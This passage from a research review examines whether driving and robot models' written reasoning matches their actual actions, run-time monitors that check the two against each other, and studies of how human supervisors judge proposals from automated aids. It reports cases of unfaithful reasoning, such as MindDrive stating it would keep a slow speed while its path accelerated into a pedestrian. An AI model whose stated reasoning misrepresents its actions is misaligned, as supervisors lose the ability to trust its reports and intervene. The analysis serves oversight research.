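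So a researcher who measured only agreement would have picked the wrong model as more faithful. The size of Alpamayo's response is less certain than its direction. Its developers trained it on real pictures, and the simulated ones used here probably weakened its vision and made its actions depend more on the text. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat their measurements as upper limits.

Researchers can also run the experiment by changing the picture. Manalu and colleagues used an image editor to remove the object that a model had cited, along with its shadows and reflections, then had the model write new reasoning and plan a new path. They prepared 157 such cases for Alpamayo 1.5, 164 for Alpamayo R1 and 104 for AutoVLA. The new texts stopped citing the missing object, so the models were not just repeating stock reasons. But the new path did not always match the new text. In one case, Alpamayo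 1.5's written decision changed from nudging right to nudging left, while its path stayed about the same. Manalu and colleagues inspected these cases by hand and do not report how often such mismatches occurred.

### Nudging right on a road that bends left

Manalu and colleagues also compared each model's unedited text with its path. In scenes where the text said the car would go left or right, they checked which side of its starting direction the path ended on. AutoVLA's path matched its text in 187 of 202 DriveLM scenes (93%) and 66 of 74 PhysicalAI-AV scenes (89%). Alpamayo 1.5's path matched in 71 of 155 scenes (46%), and Alpamayo R1's in 59 of 121 (49%). For Alpamayo 1.5, the typical endpoints of "left" and "right" paths were one centimetre apart.

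The endpoint is a poor test on a curving road, so this result is weaker evidence than it looks. A path that follows a bend of radius R for a distance s ends about s²/2R to one side. At 10 metres per second, a car covers 64 metres in 6.4 seconds. If the road bends gently to the left with a radius of 500 metres, the path ends about 4.1 metres to the left. If the car also nudged half a metre to the right, exactly as its reasoning stated, the path would still end 3.6 metres to the left, and the test would count this as a contradiction. The test would also miss the movement of a car that moved right to pass a truck and returned to the middle of its lane by the end of the path.

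If nudges and bends are unrelated, a model that performed every nudge perfectly could score about 50%, and so could a model whose text had nothing to do with its path. The results for the Alpamayo models fit either explanation. AutoVLA's "left" and "right" paths typically ended seven metres apart, which suggests that its statements were mostly about proper turns, where the endpoint test works well. AutoVLA also receives a driving instruction, so its text and path could agree because both follow that instruction. This would explain how a model's path can match its statement 93% of the time yet barely change when someone changes the statement.

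Foutter and colleagues addressed the same problem when they instructed Gemini on labelling driving data, warning it that on a curving road the path "sweeps sideways even for pure lane-keeping". Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, handled it by measuring each path against the lane it most closely follows. In their study, human annotators found that Alpamayo 1.5's path matched its text in 74 of 100 cases. That figure covers all kinds of manoeuvre and only texts that were true and sensible, so it isn't directly comparable with 46%. Still, it suggests the endpoint test understates how often the model's path matches its text.

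### Checking the plan before the robot moves

A run-time check compares text and action on every trip, before or while the robot acts. Yu and colleagues built one that gives a language model the text, the path and the path's position relative to the lane, and asks whether the text matches the path. They tested four language models as judges and scored them by F1, which combines the share of real mismatches that a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. A judge with 80% on both would score 0.8. With the raw positions alone, the judges scored 0.56 to 0.62. Adding lane information raised the scores to 0.65 to 0.82.

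Mismatches were a useful warning of danger. Of the 100 reliable texts, 26 came with a path that didn't match, and seven of those paths were unsafe. Only two of the 74 matching paths were unsafe. A perfect mismatch detector would have caught seven of the nine unsafe paths but also flagged 19 safe ones. The automatic monitor made further mistakes, and Yu and colleagues report that false alarms were common.

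The 100 texts were also selected by hand. Yu and colleagues started with 150 and removed the 50 that made an unsupported claim about the scene, proposed something unsafe or didn't make sense. Nobody would remove such texts on the road. If a text wrongly called for a lane change and the path sensibly stayed in lane, the monitor would raise an alarm about the path even though the text was wrong.

A check can also compare the written plan with what an action would achieve. Wu and colleagues' method generates ten possible movement sequences for the next step of a robot arm's written plan, such as "pick up the soup". It simulates each one and shows a vision-language model the starting picture, the predicted final picture and the written step. The robot then carries out the first sequence that the vision-language model accepts. This addresses a common failure in their tests, where the plan was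 right but the arm did something else, such as picking up the cream cheese.

With this check, the arm completed 94% to 97% of familiar tasks. On new combinations of familiar skills, the method beat earlier ones by up to 15%. After changes to the camera angle and background, it succeeded only 45% of the time, though this was the best result of the methods compared. The check also gives the written text more influence over the robot's action, whatever happens inside the model, because the vision-language model would accept a different movement if the written step were different. A drawback is that the robot also carries out wrong plans more reliably.

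These results depend on very good predictions, since the researchers tested each movement in a copy of the simulation the robot worked in. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them. The vision-language model also misjudged fine contact between gripper and object, as well as scenes where something blocked the view. The check only selects from ten sequences, so it can't help if none of them is any good.

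Another approach is to correct the text while the model is still writing it. Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, trained a monitor called TRUST to predict from the first few words whether a text will be correct. When that looks unlikely, TRUST steers the model towards other words. Another AI model judged 75.9% of Alpamayo 1.5's texts correct without TRUST and 90.0% with it. A different judge found a smaller gain on 100 scenes, from 67.8% to 79.5%.

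With TRUST, the collision rate in 300 difficult simulated scenes fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. The researchers chose these scenes because the uncorrected model strayed far from the human driver's route. The fall probably isn't explained by the tendency of such scenes to go better on any second attempt, because a rival method that chose the best of four finished texts left the collision rate in the same scenes unchanged. Across all 888 scenes, TRUST reduced collisions only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

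The same method did not help DeepThinkVLA, a model for robot arms, complete more tasks. TRUST raised the share of correct statements about whether the robot was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but task completion went from 78.9% to 78.3%. Karnik and colleagues also examined texts that described an upcoming grasp or release. They found that the gripper then moved as stated in 9.0% of cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9% and hardly moved in the rest. In some of the cases where it hardly moved, the arm may have needed to travel further before closing its gripper. This doesn't explain the results for releases, where the gripper closed nearly three times as often as it opened.

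Karnik and colleagues then replaced or removed all of DeepThinkVLA's text. The robot succeeded in 86 of 100 trials with its own text, 89 of 100 with correct text, 90 of 100 with gibberish and 91 of 100 with no text. These differences could easily be due to chance. If a supervisor corrects a false statement in this robot's text, the correction is unlikely to improve what the arm does.

### What a supervisor can infer from a trace

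A reasoning trace can contain claims about the scene, what the robot will do, and why. The supervisor needs different evidence for each kind of claim.

Claims about the scene need checking against a camera, some more than others. In Yu and colleagues' sample from Alpamayo 1.5, 61 of 75 texts about keeping to a lane were reliable, as were 40 of 52 about following another vehicle, but only 16 of 42 about changing lanes and 3 of 8 about giving way. The sample deliberately covered many kinds of scene, so these figures aren't error rates for everyday driving. But they suggest that the text is least reliable for changing lanes and giving way, the manoeuvres that a supervisor would most want to understand.

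Claims about what the robot will do need checking against its planned path, including the planned speed. In a simulated test by Zhang and colleagues, a model called MindDrive repeatedly generated text saying it was maintaining a slow or moderate speed while its planned path had the car accelerating, and the car hit a pedestrian. A supervisor who read only the text would have seen no reason to intervene. Across the study's closed-loop tests, MindDrive's stated speed decision differed from its planned path in 83.5% of frames.

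A mismatch between a model's written reasoning and its action doesn't show which one is wrong. Zhang and colleagues took cases where MindDrive's text and path conflicted and compared both with what an expert driver did. The text was wrong in 71% of conflicts and the path in 13%, so changing the path to match the text would often have made the driving worse. The supervisor has to look at the scene again, or move the vehicle to a safe position if there is no time.

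Training can almost eliminate this kind of mismatch. For each recorded scene, Zhang and colleagues worked out how the car would move if it stopped, slowed down, kept its speed or accelerated, and left out any unsafe or illegal options. They then trained their model, Commit2Drive, to produce the matching path for each remaining decision. Because one scene now had several correct paths, the model could no longer tell from the pictures alone which one to produce. Its stated decision differed from its planned path in only 1.8% of frames, and when the researchers replaced its decision with a different one, the path matched the new decision at least 99% of the time.

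Even so, in 52.4% of frames, Commit2Drive's car departed from the stated decision over the next three seconds. The model replans at every step, so a new decision can replace the old one almost immediately. A supervisor who approves "slow down" has approved a plan that may soon be out of date. The display therefore has to keep showing the current path, and a supervisor who approved a particular manoeuvre needs an alert if the robot abandons it.

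Commit2Drive's training ties the vehicle's path to the stated decision, but not to the stated reason. When the model writes that it will slow down for a pedestrian, the vehicle can reliably slow down even if the pedestrian did not influence the decision. A supervisor cannot tell from the screen whether the pedestrian mattered. The evidence has to come from earlier experiments on the same version of the model, in which someone removed the pedestrian or changed the sentence and recorded what the vehicle did.

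## Teaching supervisors to predict what the robot will do

A supervisor who knows how a robot generally behaves should need fewer explanations while it moves. "Turning left because a bed blocks the corridor" explains one turn by the delivery robot. A global explanation describes the policy behind all its turns, for example that it leaves the main corridor whenever its camera or its map shows an obstruction and the detour takes less than a minute. A supervisor who knows this rule could predict future turns. They would also know that the map alone can cause a detour, which the sentence about the bed leaves out.

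Researchers have tried several ways of teaching people to predict what a robot will do. One is a decision tree, a chart of yes-or-no checks, such as "Is the corridor blocked?", that lead to an action. Written rules can express the same checks in sentences or code. Another method is to show people chosen examples of the robot acting in a few revealing situations, from which they infer its policy. In guided practice, people set up situations in which the robot fails and find out why.

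### Explaining one answer at a time

Explaining decisions one at a time may not improve anyone's judgement. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, compared six kinds of explanation with no explanation. The six were a decision tree, the importance of each feature, similar past cases, a sentence naming the most relevant fact, a counterfactual (what would have to change for the second most likely answer to be right), and the agent's confidence, which came in two versions.

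The 286 participants answered multiple-choice questions about short stories, such as what an imaginary person would prefer or do next. An agent, shown in photographs as a small humanoid robot, suggested an answer to each question. In the main part of the study, the agent was wrong on five of 14 questions. The researchers wrote its explanations by hand, and on those five questions the explanation supported the wrong answer.

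The groups did not differ significantly in accuracy, speed, trust, or how often they followed the agent's advice, whether it was right or wrong. They did differ in how explainable they found the agent, on a questionnaire scored from 30 to 210. People who saw counterfactuals gave it an average of 177, significantly more than the 158 from people who saw no explanation. People who saw probabilities gave it 145, the lowest average for any kind of explanation. Across all participants, higher ratings correlated with more trust (0.56) but barely with more correct answers (0.15).

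Each group had only about 36 people, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Silva and colleagues also told participants that a different agent answered each question, so nothing they learned about one agent's habits could help them with the next. The study therefore could not test whether explanations help a supervisor learn the habits of a single robot, as someone who watches the same hospital robot every day might hope.

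### The same policy as a tree and as text

Tambwekar and Gombolay (2024), in *Towards reconciling usability and usefulness of policy explanations for sequential decision-making systems*, explained a whole policy. Their 231 participants watched four eight-second clips of a simulated self-driving car on a highway and chose what it would do next from five options. They then repeated the four predictions with one of four explanations: a decision tree, a computer program, a paragraph of text or a simplified text with a clearer layout. The car's policy was a decision tree with three levels of checks. All four explanations contained the whole policy, so they were equally faithful and differed only in format.

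After adjusting for how well people had done without an explanation, those with the tree got about 1.1 more of the four predictions right than those with the plain text, and about 1.3 more than those with the simplified text. But people with the simplified text rated their explanation more useful than people with the tree rated theirs. The program got the lowest ratings for ease of use.

The more computer science experience people reported, the more trees and programs helped them compared with text. One participant called the program "functionally useless" for the task. Only 46 of the 231 participants reported any such experience, and they rated it themselves, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

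Before making any predictions, some participants watched a video of the car crashing, while the others watched the same policy drive it safely to a finish line. People who saw the crash had a worse attitude towards using the agent, but they did not score significantly worse on the predictions or rate the explanation as less useful. The paper's abstract lists the crash among the factors that affect how useful explanations are, but the results support only a change in attitude.

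No group repeated the predictions without an explanation, so some of the improvement may have come from seeing the clips twice, though that can't explain why trees beat text. A bigger limitation for supervisors is that people had the explanation in front of them while they answered the questions. The test therefore probably measured how well they could look up an answer, which is useful when a supervisor is approving a route in advance but less useful when they have five seconds to decide.

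Trees are also this readable only when the policy is small. A tree with three levels of checks has up to eight endings, and one with ten levels has up to 1,024. A VLA doesn't contain a tree. Engineers can train a tree to imitate a neural network, but Tambwekar and Gombolay warn that the result may be only an understandable approximation of the network's policy.

Even an exact tree starts from what the robot has detected. If the tree includes the rule "turn left when the corridor is blocked", a supervisor who sees an empty corridor will expect the robot to go straight, but the robot will turn left if it mistakes a reflection for an obstacle.

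### When experts do better without help

Reading about a policy takes attention, and supervisors usually have other work to do. Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021), in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of explaining a policy, using a robot assistant that helps a player build a house in the video game Minecraft.

In the first experiment, 48 people watched the game, and the researchers interrupted them every two minutes to ask what was happening, how the robot was deciding and what it would do next. In the second, 30 people built the house with the robot as fast as they could. Everyone tried three displays: no explanation, a short phrase about the robot's current decision, and a decision tree with the active branch highlighted. The robot's tree had only four endings, but it changed as the building progressed.

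The researchers divided the builders into 17 experts and 13 novices by how quickly they had built the house alone. Even the novices had played the game for at least 20 hours.

| Compared with no explanation | Short phrase | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing what is happening | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Understanding how the robot decides | Better | Better |
| Predicting what it will do | No clear difference | Better |
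| Novices' building time | Shorter | No clear difference |
| Experts' building time | Longer (both displays combined) | Longer (both displays combined) |

The tree was the only display that clearly helped people predict the robot, but it didn't help anyone build faster. Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already knew well enough what a cooperative robot would do, so the display mostly distracted them. In line with this, experts were faster when the display showed only how the robot chose its actions than when it also showed how the robot guessed theirs. Both experts and novices still rated the robot with the tree as more intelligent and a better teammate than the robot without explanations.

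The difference between experts and novices needs to be replicated before anyone designs a control room around it. The researchers split the group only after noticing two clusters in the data, and the experts' slowdown only just reached statistical significance. Building time is also a poor measure of oversight.

Expertise had different effects in the two studies because each involved a different kind. People who knew computer science found the tree easier to read, while people who knew the task had less need for it. A hospital porter who becomes a robot supervisor knows the corridors but may struggle to read the tree, and an engineer may have the opposite problem.

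### Choosing the moments that matter

Most of a robot's behaviour reveals little about its policy. In an empty corridor, it hardly matters whether the delivery robot keeps slightly left or right. *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States* (Huang, Bhatia and colleagues, 2018) proposes showing people only critical states, the situations in which the choice of action matters a great deal.

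A robot that learns by trial and error often has an estimate, Q(s, a), of how well things will turn out if it takes action a in situation s. A situation is critical if

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

The left side is the gap between the best action and the average one, and t is a threshold the designer chooses. Suppose in an empty corridor the delivery robot values going straight at 10, keeping left at 9 and slowing down at 8. The average is 9, so the gap is 1. When a trolley comes out of the lift ahead, the robot values stopping at 10, slowing down at 0 and carrying on at −40. The average is −10, so the gap is 20. A threshold of 5 would select the moment with the trolley but not the one in the empty corridor.

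These values are the robot's own estimates, so the examples show what it treats as important. A supervisor may see it do the wrong thing in one of them or treat a trivial situation as urgent. They may also notice that an important situation is missing, though this is harder because nothing on the screen shows the omission.

Huang and colleagues tested this with the video game Pong. Seventy-two people either saw a set of examples with at most one flaw or learned only that the policy won 95% of the time. An example of a wrong action clearly lowered people's trust, but a missing critical state did not. Almost half of those who saw a flawless set still said they would take control in a critical situation that the policy could handle.

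In a second experiment, 60 people judged two policies for highway driving. The two crashed about equally often, but one failed in a few simple traffic situations that the other had learned to handle. One group saw ten critical states from each policy, another saw a minute of driving, and a third saw random moments. Only the group that saw critical states was significantly more willing to take control from the worse policy than from the better one.

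Supervisors need to make this kind of distinction. However, people who saw critical states were less willing than the other groups to take control from either policy in situations where the action mattered. They could tell which policy was worse but may have become too relaxed about it. The study can't show whether they did, because participants rated how likely they were to take control and never had to do so in a moving car.

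### Demonstrations with tests

People can misunderstand an example without anyone noticing. Lee, Simmons and Admoni (2024) therefore combined examples with tests in *Closed-loop Teaching via Demonstrations to Improve Policy Transparency*. In one of their tasks, a delivery robot crosses a grid with patches of mud, and people have to work out how strongly it avoids mud.

In the first demonstration, the robot takes two extra moves to avoid a patch of mud, which shows that its penalty for crossing mud is at least two moves. In the next, it drives through mud because going around would take four extra moves, so the penalty is at most four. The actual penalty is three. The person then predicts the robot's route on a new grid. If they get it wrong, the software shows the right route, gives a demonstration aimed at that mistake and tests them again.

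To choose demonstrations, the software keeps many guesses about how strongly the person thinks the robot avoids mud. It gives more weight to guesses that fit the demonstrations so far and the person's answers. It then looks for a situation where the robot's route differs from the one the person probably expects. Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2022), in *Reasoning about Counterfactuals to Improve Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, had already chosen demonstrations based on the alternatives people were likely to have in mind, much as a contrastive explanation does. That method improved people's predictions about the later lessons but worsened their predictions about the earlier ones, possibly because it moved on without checking whether people had understood.

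The 2024 study compared three groups of 68 people. One saw only demonstrations, another also took tests with feedback, and the third got extra demonstrations and tests after mistakes. The median number of demonstrations and tests was the same in every group. Afterwards, everyone predicted the robot's route in six new layouts for each of two tasks. Lee and colleagues scored the predictions by regret, which is how much worse the predicted route is than the robot's own when both are scored with the robot's costs and rewards.

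Average regret was 0.42 with demonstrations alone, 0.29 with tests and feedback, and 0.24 with the full method. The full method's 43% reduction relative to demonstrations alone was statistically significant and came mainly from the harder task, in which a robot could pick up a skateboard to travel more easily. The group given tests and feedback did not differ significantly from either of the others. People's ratings of their own understanding did not differ between the groups. On the harder task, people who took tests without the extra teaching found the method less usable than did people who only watched demonstrations.

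This is good evidence that testing helps people learn a simple policy. But the participants knew in advance which features affected the robot's choices and only had to work out how much each one counted, so a real robot's policy may be much harder to teach this way.

In the thesis *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Rithika Narayan (2025) tried to make such lessons last longer. Three groups received the same kind of teaching. One predicted routes, another predicted routes and explained its predictions in writing, and the third saw a wrong route, explained the mistake and corrected it. The wrong routes were based on common errors in Lee and colleagues' data. School pupils who correct incorrect examples often remember more later, so everyone was due to take a second test 24 to 36 hours after the first.

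Thirty-nine people took part, and 30 returned for the second test. Between the tests, the two new groups gave more correct answers on average, and the control group gave fewer. Narayan reads this as a sign of better retention, but none of the differences between the teaching methods was statistically significant. Five of the 13 people in the group that explained its predictions dropped out before the second test, leaving eight. The idea is so far neither supported nor refuted, and Narayan estimates that a proper test would need at least 20 people per group and perhaps 40, or 60 to 120 in all.

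Most participants who wrote explanations reasoned mainly about what the robot gained or lost, as the teaching method assumes. They generally predicted better than people who mainly copied earlier examples or restated the goal or the instructions. But only two people mainly copied and four mainly restated, so this comparison is weak too.

### Making the robot fail on purpose

All these methods teach people what a robot does when it correctly perceives its surroundings. Balali, Hudspeth and colleagues taught people how a robot's perception fails in *Development and Evaluation of Exploratory Experiences to Facilitate Reasoning About Robotic Systems* (2023). They built a table-top hospital with a small model robot, and participants looked at it through a tablet that showed what the robot's laser would measure.

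The experimenter put the robot in two corridors that produced the same laser pattern, so participants could see why it might be unable to identify which one it was in. They also saw the laser miss a glass door and a table with thin legs. In a separate exercise on object detection, participants themselves made a camera system miss a wet-floor sign by moving the camera to odd angles, changing the light, hiding part of the sign or putting similar objects around it.

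In the test, people picked the pictures in which the robot would fail, then chose the reason and the best fix. This is closer to supervision than predicting a route is, because someone could correctly guess that the robot will get lost in a corridor and still propose a brighter lamp, which wouldn't help a laser sensor.

Practice improved people's understanding of navigation failures. It helped little with object detection, because they did well before the training. In *Crafting Quality Law and Policy for Robotics*, a summary of the same project, Grimm, Smart and colleagues attribute their early success to everyday apps that use computer vision. Training time may therefore be better spent on sensors that work unlike human eyes.

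The hands-on exercises worked better than videos of the same activities. Balali and colleagues think causing a failure teaches more than watching one, but acknowledge that people may also have paid more attention with an experimenter in the room. They designed the exercises mainly for people who make laws and policy about robots, and did not test whether participants would supervise a robot better.

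### Will it help with a rare failure?

Experience at work may not fill the gaps that training leaves. In the five-week hospital study by Gebellí and colleagues, staff in their first week with the patrol robot averaged 0.30 when tested on topics they could have learned about, and staff who had worked alongside it for at least a month averaged 0.37. Their self-rated understanding of these topics averaged 0.36 and 0.58, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, partly because holidays and shift changes kept the groups small. But time logged in to the app correlated with how well staff felt they understood these topics (0.62) and hardly at all with their test scores (0.10).

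The app also had a button that gave more information about an alarm. One explanation was that the robot had assumed a door was closed because it found no way into the room. Someone who knows this can predict a false alarm when a bed blocks an open doorway. Staff who never pressed the button had no way to learn this, no matter how many ordinary alarms they handled.

A supervisor can score well on a prediction test without being able to predict the robot's mistakes. Suppose the delivery robot chooses a route 1,000 times a month and gets five wrong. A supervisor who always predicts the sensible route will be right 99.5% of the time but miss all five errors. Researchers therefore need to include many more failures in the test than occur in normal use, and to score them separately.

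Some evidence suggests that learning carries over to new situations. The participants taught by Lee and colleagues predicted the robot's routes in layouts they had never seen. But those layouts rearranged familiar features, and the robot always took the best route by its own criteria, so participants never had to predict a mistake.

Huang and colleagues asked about situations that the worse driving policy handled badly, but they chose their examples from 10,000 recorded time steps per policy. A situation that arises on average once in 100,000 steps has only about a 10% chance of appearing in such a recording, and no selection method can show a situation that wasn't recorded. The researchers suspect that a policy with senseless critical states will fail somewhere outside its training even if it performs well within it, but they leave the question open.

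Guided practice seems the most promising preparation for rare failures, because a trainer can put a glass door in front of the robot even if it would normally meet one only once a year. But practice covers only the failures the trainer has thought of, and Balali and colleagues tested people largely on the kinds they had just practised. Researchers could run a harder test by leaving one kind of failure out of the training. For example, they could train supervisors with glass doors and identical corridors, then check weeks later whether they expect trouble when the robot reaches a wet, reflective floor.

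## Accepting good proposals and rejecting bad ones

However good the training, a supervisor has to judge each proposal as it arrives. When the delivery robot proposes using the side passage, the supervisor should accept if a bed blocks the corridor and reject if the robot is relying on an old map. An explanation could help the supervisor accept good proposals, reject bad ones, or both. It could also do harm by making every proposal sound reasonable.

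Most experiments on this decision involve uncrewed vehicles, such as drones and robot boats. A volunteer receives a series of missions, and for each one a computer aid recommends a plan (Plan A) and offers an alternative (Plan B). On some missions, Plan B is the better choice. The researchers vary how much of the aid's reasoning appears on the screen and measure the hit rate and the correct rejection rate, counting a choice of Plan B as a rejection.

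This design is easy to score, but it makes rejection easier than it is in practice. With only two plans, anyone who rejects the wrong one automatically picks the right one. A hospital supervisor who rejects the side passage still has to find a route that works.

### Showing the plan, the reasons and the doubts

The design goes back to *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management*, in which Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) had people complete eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. At the lowest level, the agent gave only its plan. At the middle level, it added its reasons, such as the vehicles' speed and coverage. At the highest level, it also listed uncertainties, for example "It is uncertain how fog will affect speed." At every level, the agent was wrong on three of the eight missions.

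The rates below come from *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence research agency. For the lowest level, the review gives only the differences from the middle level, so those rates are calculated by subtraction.

| What the agent showed | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | about 76% | about 55% |
| Plan and reasons | 87% | 67% |
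| Plan, reasons and uncertainty | 89% | 81% |

The reasons helped people both accept good plans and reject bad ones. Adding the uncertainty hardly changed the hit rate but raised correct rejections by another 14 percentage points. At these rates, people would choose the right plan on about 5.5 of the eight missions at the lowest level and 6.9 at the highest. Sensitivity (d') rises from about 0.8 to 2.1 with little change in bias, so people got better at telling good plans from bad ones. They took no longer to decide and reported no higher workload.

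This is the strongest evidence among the vehicle experiments that transparency can protect against errors, probably in large part because of the kind of error involved. The agent went wrong because it lacked outside information, such as the commander's intentions or an intelligence report, but what it showed about its own reasoning was always accurate. Similarly, the delivery robot might correctly report a bed in the corridor without knowing that cleaners have just closed the side passage. A supervisor who has heard about the closure can see that the robot's reasons don't include it. If the robot has instead mistaken a reflection for a bed, its reasons are themselves wrong, and the supervisor may have no information that exposes the mistake.

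Each person also met only three wrong plans per level, so one person's correct rejection rate could only be 0, 33, 67 or 100%.

Adding detail to an explanation can make people worse at rejecting bad proposals. Bhaskara also describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which people guided a convoy and an agent recommended route changes. People accepted fewer wrong recommendations when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. When it also said how old that information was, most of this benefit disappeared, possibly because the extra detail made the situation more ambiguous. Although people accepted the fewest wrong recommendations with the reason-only version, they rated it as less usable than either of the others, and their trust tended to be lowest with it.

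### Two hundred missions with an aid that miscalculates

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) tested an aid whose calculations could be wrong. Each of 131 students completed 200 missions, half with less transparency and half with more. The aid recommended the right vehicle 75% of the time, and participants learned in training that it was only reasonably reliable.

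People had up to 25 seconds to choose between two vehicles. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easy each vehicle was to detect, and the importance of each criterion varied by mission. Rain and other conditions along a vehicle's path could change its values on these criteria. The aid made mistakes by missing one of these conditions or getting its effect wrong.

The less transparent display showed how much weight the aid gave each criterion. The more transparent one also showed which vehicle the aid considered better on each criterion, which conditions it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for them, so a person could catch an omission by noticing a symbol that was on the map but not on the graph. But finding a mistake didn't prove the recommendation wrong, because the aid had made an error in 10% of the missions where it recommended the right vehicle.

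The table gives the results for the 64 people who saw no confidence labels.

| | Less transparency | More transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Correct rejection rate | 0.72 | 0.73 |
| Sensitivity, d' | 1.79 | 2.18 |
| Bias, c | −0.23 | −0.40 |
| Time for a correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload, 1 to 10 | 4.56 | 4.31 |
| Trust, 1 to 5 | 2.29 | 2.58 |

Every difference except the one in correct rejections was statistically significant. Across 100 missions, people accepted four or five more good plans and caught almost no additional bad ones. The 131 participants together faced more than 3,000 wrong plans at each level, enough to reveal a big improvement in catching errors if there had been one.

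The display therefore mostly improved efficiency. A hospital using one like it could expect quicker approvals and fewer pointless refusals, but about as many wrong detours would go ahead as before. The improvement is still worth having, since neither rate got worse.

The growing bias towards acceptance isn't necessarily a fault either. When an aid is right three times out of four, it makes sense for people to accept its plans more often than they reject them. If both kinds of mistake did equal harm, the best bias with the more transparent display would be about −0.5 by the payoff rule for setting a cut-off, and people would have accepted slightly too rarely. But if accepting a wrong plan does over a quarter more harm than rejecting a right one, as it usually would in a hospital, they accepted too often. These are rough estimates based on group averages.

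The aid helped less than the table suggests. In 20 practice missions without it, the same people chose the right vehicle 84% of the time, taking 14 seconds per decision. With the aid, they were right about 82% of the time when transparency was lower and about 87% when it was higher. On missions where the aid was wrong, they were right only 73% of the time. Its wrong recommendations may have misled them, or those missions may have been harder. Because the practice missions came first, the comparison probably overstates the aid's benefit.

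Participants learned after every mission whether they and the aid had been right. A hospital supervisor who approves an unnecessary detour may never find out, and so has less chance to learn when to be suspicious.

### Labels that show how sure the aid is

The other 67 participants also saw a label on each mission showing that the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these meant 90% and 60% confidence. The labels were accurate. Each appeared on 50 of every 100 missions, and the aid's recommendation was wrong on five of the "highly" confident missions and 20 of the "somewhat" confident ones.

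| Display | Label | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less transparency | Somewhat confident | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Less transparency | Highly confident | 0.89 | 0.62 |
| More transparency | Somewhat confident | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| More transparency | Highly confident | 0.93 | 0.67 |

People clearly used the labels. When the aid was highly confident, they decided faster and accepted more plans, both good and bad. Their sensitivity, or ability to tell good plans from bad, stayed about the same. Overall, the group with labels was no more accurate than the group without them, with hit rates of 0.89 and 0.88 and correct rejection rates of 0.72 and 0.73, respectively.

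One reason may be that Plan A was more likely to be right than wrong even when the aid was only somewhat confident, so somebody with no other information should have accepted it under either label. Tatasciore and colleagues contrast their result with a 2006 study by McGuirl and Sarter, in which confidence information made pilots less likely to follow wrong advice about ice on the aircraft. In that study, low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so pilots could do well just by rejecting it. Some did, which meant they also rejected advice that was correct.

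A confidence label such as "somewhat confident" also gives the supervisor a reason to look harder without showing what to check. The uncertainty messages in Mercado and colleagues' experiment specified what was uncertain, such as the effect of fog on speed. This could explain why those messages helped people reject wrong plans, while the labels only made people more or less willing to accept plans. This explanation is still a guess, because nobody has compared the two kinds of message in the same task.

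The labels in this experiment were more reliable than those many robots could produce, because the researchers had fixed in advance how often each would be right. A delivery robot may be highly confident when it mistakes a reflection for a bed, and the supervisor would then see a confident label on the kind of error the label is supposed to expose.

### More transparency, fewer errors caught

Other vehicle experiments have produced less reassuring results. Tatasciore and colleagues report that two of their group's earlier studies also found that sensitivity improved mostly because people accepted more good advice. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, more transparency made people worse at telling the aid's right recommendations from its wrong ones. They agreed with the aid more and rejected fewer of its wrong recommendations. An average of acceptance rates could easily have hidden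 this harm.

The aid's reliability also matters. Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2023), in *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, gave 193 people an aid that was either 65% or 90% reliable. All of them saw the aid's final scores and which vehicle it rated better. Half also saw how it had reached those scores. On each of 120 missions, people chose a plan and said whether the aid's information was accurate. A hit counted only if both answers were right, so people got no credit for accepting a good plan for the wrong reason.

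Showing the calculations raised the hit rate from 0.88 to 0.94 and cut the time for a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds. It helped most with the unreliable aid, because people no longer rejected too much of that aid's good advice. This is a success for calibrated trust, because people judged the specific proposal instead of the aid's general record.

Showing the calculations did not increase correct rejections. Among people who saw them, the correct rejection rate was 0.76 with the unreliable aid and 0.65 with the reliable one. People who used the reliable aid without seeing its calculations scored about the same, 0.67. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people who trusted the aid's record didn't examine the details closely. They say they can't tell whether people failed to look or looked and failed to understand. Finding out would require eye tracking or a display that people have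 to uncover piece by piece.

The evidence that reliability itself lowered the rate is fairly weak. Reliability's effect did not differ significantly between the two levels of transparency, and the p-value of 0.02 for the drop from 0.76 to 0.65 appears to come from a one-sided test. Each person with the reliable aid also saw at most 12 wrong plans.

A more reliable aid can be safer overall even if people reject a smaller share of its wrong plans. If one aid proposed 10 wrong plans in 100 and people caught 65% of them, three or four would go ahead. If another proposed 35 and people caught 76%, about eight would. But supervisors may add the least protection where the organisation is relying on them to catch the few remaining errors.

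Reminding people to be careful may not help. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested feedback that told people to take their time and check the display carefully when their trust did not match the aid's performance. More transparency again improved accuracy, speed, workload, trust and usability. The feedback did not improve accuracy, with or without the extra transparency.

### Professionals at ships and radar screens

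Students in laboratory studies have little at stake and no experience of the job. The thesis *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control* tested 34 ship navigators with an autonomous collision-avoidance system. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance, but not their mental workload. This makes it less likely that the benefits found in the laboratory are limited to students. The results don't show whether navigators catch more of the system's mistakes, because supervisory performance can improve in other ways.

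The thesis's review of 17 experiments has the same problem. It found that transparency had promising effects on situation awareness and performance without adding workload, both when people responded to proposals and when they supervised an agent. Results varied between tasks and kinds of agent. But better "performance" in such a summary can mean that people accepted more good advice, which was nearly all that improved in the 200-mission experiment.

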